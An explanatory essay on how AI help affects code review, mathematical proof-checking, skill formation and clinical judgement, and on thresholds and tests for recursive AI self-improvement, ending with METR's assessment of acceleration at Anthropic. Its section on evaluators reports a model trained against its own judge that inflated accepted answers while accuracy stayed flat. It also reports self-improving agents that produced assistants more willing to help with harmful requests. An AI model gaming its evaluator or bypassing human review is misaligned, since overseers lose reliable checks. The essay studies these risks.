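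Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from that review to approval. The volume of code probably explains more of the decline, as does the company's decision late in the period to let AI approve some changes automatically.

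The share of changes that programmers later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring about sudden failures, but this measure would not reveal code that works today but nobody at the company understands. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects, where the gains were largest, so most firms should expect a smaller increase in output.

Code for AI research shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share hardly changed from early 2024 onwards. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the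 rate was already lower than for others in early 2024, at about 50 per cent, before agents were in use, and it later fell below 30 per cent.

If people cannot keep up, much of the extra code may never reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With the most advanced tools, developers saved 180 per cent more sets of edits but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases.

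Demirer and colleagues explain this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more AI output can make up for a shortage of human effort. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a driver for every car. They estimate a value of 0.25, which is close to that extreme. For a single stage of production in which AI output A and human effort H count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

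output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With A and H both at 1, output is 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise it to no more than 1.26.

The 0.25 comes from fitting this kind of model to the way the gains shrink from one stage to the next, not from observing reviewers hold up releases. Much of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. That would fit the study's finding that more new applications appeared in most of the four online stores examined, but total use of new applications did not rise in any of them.

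### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has a similar problem, with fewer qualified reviewers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model did most of the work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

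OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected two related ones. The company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but the share with errors may be higher, because specialists could not have read most of the others in a day.

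About 42 per cent of the main results in the 700 AI mathematical works OpenAI published come with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Lean rejects a proof if a sign error breaks the argument, so a reader who trusts Lean does not have to read through the proof, even if it is a thousand pages long.

The reader still has to check the formal statement, including its definitions. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, an open problem, but the definition of "prime" in the Lean file accidentally includes every odd number. The proof then takes one line, because any even number n equals 1 + (n − 1), and both parts are odd. Lean would accept this proof, but a mathematician who read the definition would reject it.

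The written paper may also differ from the proof that Lean checked. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The model took 88 hours to find the solution, and putting it into Lean and verifying it took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Someone who studies the paper is therefore studying an argument that Lean has not checked. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

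Lean also cannot establish whether a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Lean cannot show whether anyone needed the answer, either. Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions in the October release.

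Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten in Chile found that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better than he had seen before. Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, a reprint of an article by a mathematician at Monash University, describes a senior colleague who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it incomprehensible.

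Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn methods, which they use in their own work and in judging later proofs. An unreadable proof may still be correct, but they learn little from it except that the statement is true, so they miss practice with those methods.

Very few people can judge the hardest results. OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any program can solve certain logic problems. The group examining it includes two of the people who proposed the hypothesis. They are working unpaid and have stressed that their involvement does not certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. The day before, an independent advisory panel had recommended that companies not choose who sees such results first, because this gives some mathematicians better access than others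 and lets the company benefit from their reputation.

### What people learn when a machine helps

A novice who relies on AI may finish a task without learning how to do it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant built on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

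The programmers who used AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and those without it averaged 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The largest difference was on debugging, the skill people most need for checking a program. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI.

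Quiz scores varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Four people had it write all the code, and they finished fastest but averaged 39 per cent. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65 per cent, almost as much as the group without AI. These groups are small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later.

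In an early test for the trial, on another recruitment platform, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did.

Two other studies also found that the way people use AI matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone than those who didn't. Some of this difference may be because weaker solvers were more likely to ask.

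*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true of users who had also qualified for elite contests. A likely reason is that the elite contests ban AI, so even people who practised with AI had to learn to program without it to qualify.

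No large study settles the matter. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), records of AI use contain millions of observations but do not measure learning, while the experiments that do measure it have at most about a thousand participants.

### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The best evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a polyp that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it.

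*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence beyond this study that doctors lose skill in this way. The study did not assign anyone at random, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

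| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while the system was on. Their rate was still higher after it was turned off, but that improvement disappears once the analysis adjusts for differences in the patients. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last. Using the AI neither improved nor harmed these doctors' later performance, though this result is uncertain because three of the seven did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

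Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding something changed by a factor of 0.69 in the Polish study (margin of error 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 in the Norwegian study (0.76 to 1.12), where 1 means no change. The Norwegian data are therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss would fit both studies.

There may also be a real difference between the Norwegian and Polish doctors. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors even when they were using it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures during the same months, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

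In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors new to endoscopy and found that those who had trained with AI later did better without it. With so few doctors, the better group may have been more talented to begin with.

Spotting a polyp takes quick perception, and doctors do it many times a day. A research director may have to decide only once a month whether to trust a surprising result. None of these studies measured that kind of skill, which could fade faster or more slowly than the ability to spot polyps.

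### Whether people catch a model's mistakes

Even a skilled person may accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated test of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), but wrong advice pushed accuracy below what the professionals achieved with no advice. Trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often than specialists do. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, which is when a check would be most valuable. Showing people the system's reasons does not reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more.

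People can make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent among doctors with access to a language model and 74 per cent among those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher on the same cases than the doctors without it, so it must also have done much better than most of the doctors who could consult it. Those doctors either rejected its good answers or did not ask the questions that would have produced them.

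Later studies are a little more favourable to the combination. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions about patient care, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors first learn how to use AI.

How much people benefit from a model's help depends on what they already know. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that the benefit shrank markedly when the model's answers were biased. Novices therefore gain the most from a model's help but are also the most exposed to its errors.

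### When a human check adds nothing

A human reviewer, like a model that reviews its own answers, improves the results only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. Suppose she corrects 40 per cent of the wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of the right ones. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, she adds 8 percentage points and loses 4, a gain of 4. If the next model is right 90 per cent of the time, she adds 4 points and loses 4.5, so the results would be slightly better without her, even though she is as skilled as before. In practice she would probably also correct a smaller share of the better model's mistakes.

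A check also adds nothing if it finds only what another check has already found. Suppose a test suite misses 10 of 100 faults, and a reviewer working alone would catch half of the 100. If she is as likely to catch the faults that the tests miss as any others, 5 remain, but all 10 remain if she catches only faults that the tests also catch.

This kind of overlap is a risk when people use AI to understand what they are reviewing. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. If the model that explains the code shares a misunderstanding with the model that wrote it, the reviewer may read a clear explanation and approve code that does the wrong thing.

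However, counting right answers can undervalue human checks. A hospital may gladly accept ten unnecessary second examinations to avoid missing one tumour, even though the doctor who orders them is usually wrong. People can also reject a correct result because it answers the wrong question, as Khaitan and colleagues did with two valid Lean proofs. Such a rejection cannot count as right when answers are scored only against the original question.

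### How machines can make checking easier

Machines can help check work as well as do it. Formal proofs are the strongest example. Sutherland's concern about the 722 manuscripts applies mainly to those without a formal proof, and OpenAI plans to add more of these proofs. Mathematicians used to spend a lot of time writing formal proofs, but the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours to formalise and verify.

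In software, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 per cent at the company that He and colleagues studied. People read less, but the share of changes that were reversed did not rise. The AI reviewers may have caught much of what people would have caught, or human reviews may never have caught many serious faults. Reviewers report that they do not simply accept what the AI tells them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 89 per cent of developers said they had checked whether an AI's comments on a pull request were valid.

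Criticism from a model is less conclusive than a proof. The Monash mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results in OpenAI's release, and it called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full audit by experts. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been right, or it may have failed to follow a correct proof by a stronger model. Its answer could show her where to look, but she would still need an expert to find out whether the proof was correct.

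A quarter of the developers had used AI to decide which parts of a change deserved attention. This saves time, but people may never see a fault that the AI misses. Reviewers can reduce this risk by also reading a random sample of changes. A sample of a hundred has a more than 99 per cent chance of including a fault that affects one change in twenty, but only about a 10 per cent chance of including one that affects one change in a thousand. Catching rare, serious faults therefore still requires tests or proofs that cover every change.

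People can also use a machine to understand its work better. Two programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had the assistant write code, then asked it questions until they understood the code. They took about four and a half minutes longer than those who only pasted in its answers and averaged 86 per cent on the quiz, the highest of any group.

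## The point at which machines would drive their own improvement

Licklider described the partnership between people and computers as temporary. It would end if AI systems could keep improving without human judgement, and current models seem to lack at least two abilities this requires. Yang, quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), says a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal down into smaller tasks by itself. People still decide which part of the code a model should improve. Models are also not good enough at judging their own results, so developers have to check the code line by line.

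Developers don't always manage to review the code that models write, and the share that goes unreviewed is growing. A company can evidently get by with less checking, at least for a while, but that does not mean models have learned to judge their own work.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than from the work people do on it. "Mainly" is hard to define here. Suppose a researcher takes an afternoon to choose a direction, and agents then spend a month following it. The agents put in nearly all the hours, but they might have wasted the month if she had not chosen well, and she would have had only an idea without them. As long as each side achieves almost nothing without the other, nobody can say whose work the improvement mainly comes from. The crossover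 becomes clear only when a laboratory could lose its researchers and still make most of its progress.

### Three separate thresholds

The crossover is distinct from two other thresholds that are easily confused with it. One is the ability to build a successor without human involvement, which Anthropic describes as systems "capable of fully building their own successors". The other is self-amplification, where each improvement leads to a larger one and progress keeps accelerating. A system could pass any one of these thresholds without passing the other two.

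A system might build a slightly better successor by itself, while a laboratory's staff, working with the same system, could build a much better one. The laboratory would then keep its staff, and most of the improvement would still come from them. The gains from the system's own line of successors might also shrink towards nothing, for example from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5.

A laboratory could also pass only the crossover. Its agents might supply most of the ideas and run nearly all the experiments, while people still approved every new model because the law required it or they were being cautious. If each improvement was harder to find than the last, progress could slow even though machines were doing most of the work.

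*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) explains how self-amplification could happen without the other two, although this sounds less likely. The paper treats recursive self-improvement as a property of a whole research organisation, including its people. Agents might do less than half of the inventive work and still make the researchers so much more productive that each new model brought a bigger improvement than the last. But a highly autonomous agent contributes little to the next model if most of its results fail the laboratory's checks.

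*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes AI taking part in research from a sustained process of improvement. It adds that an autonomous system may still depend on people for its power supply, chips and buildings, so anyone who calls a system autonomous has to specify what people still do. By this standard, a figure such as the share of code that Claude writes is not evidence that Anthropic has passed any of the three thresholds.

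### A scale with five levels

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper from September 2026, divides the road to a self-improving system into five levels. According to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale che crea i successori*, 35 Chinese researchers signed it. They include researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the levels roughly like this:

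- **Level 1:** The system carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed.
- **Level 2:** The system chooses how to upgrade itself.
- **Levels 3 and 4:** The system works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after its release.
- **Level 5:** The system keeps refining the methods by which AI improves.

An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers is not on the scale.

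People designed R-Zero's entire training procedure, so it seems to fit level 1. The agents in RSI Arena chose their own data and training methods, which is closer to level 2. Recursa's notes on how to revise its own instructions have some features of level 5, although nobody has shown that they help. A system can apparently do a little of what the top level requires without mastering the levels below. The scale covers which decisions a system makes but not how good they are, so a level 5 system's improvements could still get smaller and smaller.

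The Chinese researchers expect progress to vary by field, with a fairly clear path in software and a harder one in robotics and scientific discovery, but they give no timetable. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, they also concede that such systems could need enormous computing power and human supervision, and that the effort would be pointless if new models cost more to develop and test than they were worth. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model that people built.

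### Testing whether a system improves better than before

A rising benchmark score cannot show that a system has become better at improving itself. Suppose an agent rewrites itself four times and its score rises by 2, 3, 5 and then 8 points. It may have become better at rewriting itself, or it may have reached a version whose flaws were easy to fix.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) prove in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that further runs of the same kind may never settle whether the improver's skill makes a difference. If each version of a system works only on itself, the results always fit an explanation in which that skill makes no difference. In their example, two starting systems, A and B, both score zero, and any improver adds 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally good.

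The remedy is to let both improvers work on the same thing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test, and the ignition test for AIDE² uses the same idea.

1. Researchers make two identical copies of a third system.
2. The old system improves one copy and the new system improves the other, with the same budget.
3. An evaluator that neither system can change scores both copies on tasks that neither system has used.
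4. The researchers repeat the whole comparison several times, because a single run may be lucky.

If the old system raises the third system's score from 50 points to 54, and the new system raises it from 50 to 57, the new system is the better improver by 3 points. To show that improvement is accelerating, the researchers would have to repeat the test over several generations and find that this advantage was growing, say from 3 points to 4 and then to 6.

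The evaluator that checks an improvement must also make different mistakes from the evaluator that guided it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a study in which a model trained against its own judge. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20 per cent. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

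Even a fixed and honest evaluator can make a useless loop look productive. Suppose an agent makes 99 proposals, none of which changes the true quality of the system, and each score contains some random error. If the loop accepts every proposal that beats the best score so far, the expected number of acceptances is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

because the second of two equally good versions has one chance in two of scoring highest, the third has one in three, and so on. AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 proposals, which is not far above 4.2. Its results on benchmarks that played no part in the selection are therefore much better evidence that it works.

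### How many claims come with such a test

Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for preprints posted up to 17 October 2026 whose title or abstract mentions recursive self-improvement or a close variant. They found 90 studies that apply the term to their own system and report experiments on it. Of these, 26 claim that the system became better at improving. The table shows what those 26 compared.

| Comparison | Studies |
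|---|---|
| Earlier and later improver, same starting point, equal budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improver, same starting point, budgets not stated to be equal | 3 |
| Whole runs in which the improver could or could not change | 7 |
| Something else, such as a fixed and a changing evaluator | 9 |
| No comparison | 3 |

Only the four studies in the first row report a full swap test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison, in which the starting agent made every edit in one of the two runs, is the kind in the third row. It suggests that letting the editor change helped over the whole run. But the editors in the two runs worked on different agents, so the comparison does not show that a later editor was better than an earlier one.

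MetaRSI provides the clearest of the four results. It gave one copy of a released system to the original improver and another to an updated improver, with equal budgets. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2. In STOP, an older system, the updated improver did better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Sivia learned a way of revising skills that beat its initial one when both started from the same skill. MASS showed gains with model judges, but its scores on two benchmarks that run the code stayed flat.

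These results make it plausible that a system can become a somewhat better improver. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) largely agree in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*. They find that systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but that no study has established reliably accelerating improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count how many studies repeat the swap test over several generations, but only 20 of the 90 studies ran their whole loop at least twice and checked the results independently.

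Their count also has weaknesses. A language model read the papers first and made many mistakes. A person independently read a random sample, and a third reader sided with the person in 174 of their 177 disagreements with the model. The figures in the table are more reliable because an independent coder assessed every comparison in it. The search missed work that does not use the phrase, and a study that reports no swap test might well have passed one.

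### How much the remaining human work slows a project

A better improver will not speed up research much if it keeps having to wait for people. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for this kind of delay. If machines do a share s of the work and become k times as fast at it, while people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and agents take over 90 hours of that work and do it 50 times as fast. The agents' part then takes 1.8 hours. People still need 10 hours for theirs, so the project takes 11.8 hours and the speed-up is about 8.5. Infinitely fast agents would reduce the total only to 10 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

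| Share done by machines | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |

Once agents are fast, taking over more of the human work speeds up a project far more than making the agents faster still. If agents work at 50 times human speed, raising their share of the work from 90 to 99 per cent makes the project about four times as fast, while making them infinitely fast with their share still at 90 per cent speeds it up by less than a fifth.

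The formula assumes that people keep doing all of their part. In practice they may review less or approve changes unread, which removes the check along with the delay. The slow part also includes anything that agents cannot speed up. If a third of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten, the speed-up can't exceed three, even with no people involved.

### When one gain leads to a larger one

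A project that runs 8.5 times as fast is not necessarily accelerating. Whether progress accelerates depends on what each gain contributes to the next one. Suppose a laboratory makes its research 10 per cent more productive, and that each gain produces a further gain r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they add up to

10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 per cent

or slightly more if each gain multiplies the last. If r is 0.9, the total approaches 100 per cent. If r is exactly 1, every round adds another 10 per cent. Above 1, the gains grow without limit for as long as r stays there. At 1.1, for example, ten rounds add up to 159 per cent.

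Crossing the threshold is hard to notice as it happens. After three rounds, the total improvement is 27 per cent if r is 0.9 and 33 per cent if r is 1.1, and ordinary variation in research could easily hide the difference.

Burtsev works out what such a ratio depends on in a research organisation. His version is

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a better model could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how fast further progress gets harder. Suppose one improvement to the model could make research 3 per cent more productive, but only 40 per cent of that benefit reaches the next model, and the next improvement is 2 per cent harder. R is then (3 × 0.4)/2, or 0.6. If the laboratory gets better at testing and adopting what its agents produce, so that 80 per cent of the benefit gets through, R rises to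 1.2 and the laboratory crosses the threshold without a better model and without removing anyone from the loop.

In the simplest version of this model, more money or computing power does not change R, because researchers find good ideas faster but also run out of easy ones faster, by the same proportion. Rapid progress therefore does not prove self-amplification, since a laboratory with an R of 0.6 could outpace one with an R of 1.2 if it had a much larger budget.

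The time it takes to turn an improvement into a new model also limits how quickly an early advantage can grow. However fast the research goes, the advantage takes at least ln 2/ln R development cycles to double. With R at 1.2, that is 3.8 cycles, or about 23 months if each cycle takes six months.

Self-amplification can also stop. Burtsev measures progress within one approach to AI, x, on a scale from 0 (today) to 1 (the most the approach can achieve). In his main scenarios, the difficulty is 2/(1 − x). If χa stays at 3, R starts at 1.5, falls to 1 when x is 1/3 and reaches 0.75 when x is 1/2. After that, only a new approach could restart the acceleration. He chose these functions to illustrate the possibilities, not as forecasts.

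The two formulas together suggest that faster agents alone would not sustain acceleration. When agents do 90 per cent of the work at human speed, making them 10 per cent faster speeds up the whole project by 9 per cent. When they already work 50 times as fast as people, the same improvement speeds it up by only 1.4 per cent. If faster work were the only benefit, r would therefore fall towards zero. To keep r above 1, each generation of agents would have to take over more of the work people still do, or find substantially better ideas.

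### Friction inside laboratories

Nathan Lambert thinks losses of this kind will prevent an explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to AI development and expects rapid progress for a year or more. But he predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, because friction grows as laboratories add agents and computing power.

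Lambert argues in part that the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single measure, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a model with a lower error is not always more useful. Good researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of models but never changed his job.

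RSI Arena is a partial answer, since its agents trained working assistants without a benchmark to aim at. But some of those assistants became more willing to help with harmful requests, which is the kind of damage in other areas that Lambert has in mind. Nearly matching an existing product is also easier than gaining the last few per cent at the frontier, where there is no example to follow.

Lambert's argument about numbers is stronger. A researcher benefits a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Agents could take over assigning tasks, as they did in Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models. Lambert expects them to have the same problem, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. If ten agents make independent attempts that each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at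 least one succeeds is 65 per cent. If all ten try the same thing, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Developers can reduce the overlap by giving agents different instructions or using different models, but the models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues agreed on wrong predictions, which suggests that these measures have a limited effect.

He also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The supporting evidence is that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a poor measure of discovery, since their number depends on patent law and includes trivial inventions as well as important ones. The patent record also comes from researchers whose abilities stayed much the same, while in the improvement loop the researchers get better too. Burtsev's formula already includes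 the brake as σ, so the dispute is about whether difficulty grows faster than the benefit of better researchers.

One of Lambert's readers replies that better models will produce better training data, especially in mathematics, where the supply of useful material is almost endless. The reader says programming and physics will follow. The experiments with invented tasks give this some support in code and mathematics, though R-Zero's gains soon ran out.

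Another objection is that Lambert's account of friction inside one company leaves out cooperation between laboratories. In Burtsev's model, two laboratories can each have an R below 1 and still amplify each other. Suppose a gain of 10 points at either one leads to 6 more points there and 5 at the other, which reads the published results or hires the same people. Together they turn 10 points into 11, although neither could keep the process going alone.

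### Experiments, chips and people who pay for them

Even a brilliant automated researcher has to test its ideas. Lambert names the time to run experiments as one of the final bottlenecks. If waiting for experiments takes up 40 per cent of a project, agents that do everything else instantly will make the project only 2.5 times as fast. If they could choose experiments well enough to need only half as many, it would be 5 times as fast.

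Agents can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, either by speeding up the training code or by testing ideas on small models first. Speeding up the code yields no further savings once it makes full use of the chips. The evidence on small models is mixed. The agents' remedies for model faults carried over to larger models, but their method for weak supervision did not carry over cleanly. Small experiments can probably replace many large ones, but laboratories would still need some large ones to learn which small-scale results hold for larger models.

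Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, considers the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He told Live Science that a system can't improve itself recursively unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. He notes that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades without starting such a process.

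The older programs could not write software or plan experiments, so their history offers limited reassurance about current systems. Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the abilities of current systems in programming, mathematics, research and long tasks make recursive self-improvement seem plausible for the first time. He doesn't claim to know where it would lead, and says people lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes.

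Bentley's conditions also fit some of the thresholds better than others. A system that had to make its own chips would be very far from building a successor with nobody involved. But a system could pass the crossover using chips that people made, just as a human researcher can make a discovery with a microscope she didn't build. Physical testing matters most in fields such as robotics and medicine, while testing a change to a training program takes only a computer.

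Hardware could still keep r low over a longer period. Once agents have found most of the savings in software, further progress may require buying more chips, and waiting for new factories would delay the loop by years. Lambert doubts that companies will give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of computing power for experiments that no person directs, although he does not consider this a large source of friction. This limit depends on what research managers will allow, and they may allow more if a competitor does so first.

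## How much AI already speeds up AI research, and when the threshold is expected

Lambert's case for friction and Burtsev's formula describe what should happen inside a laboratory. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR published an outside estimate of what had happened inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the public version. Even people who accept the estimate disagree about which threshold, if any, the speedup crosses.

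### What METR was able to examine

METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and the computing power it used, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration met with them often and did some of the analysis.

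Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore depended on Anthropic for the scores. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

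Anthropic could redact anything not already public in return for giving METR access. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what had been removed. It concedes that readers must rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could be "a roadmap for others to go faster". Publishing them might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that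 its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

### A steeper line after October 2025

The public part of METR's case relies mainly on an index of benchmark scores. A single benchmark is a poor guide to progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which also covers models it has never released. METR could place those models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date most Anthropic employees got access to them.

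METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A year at the later rate therefore brings as much progress as about 23 months at the earlier one, or 18 to 34 months across the confidence interval.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR had reason to be sceptical of any large acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow a great deal to compensate.

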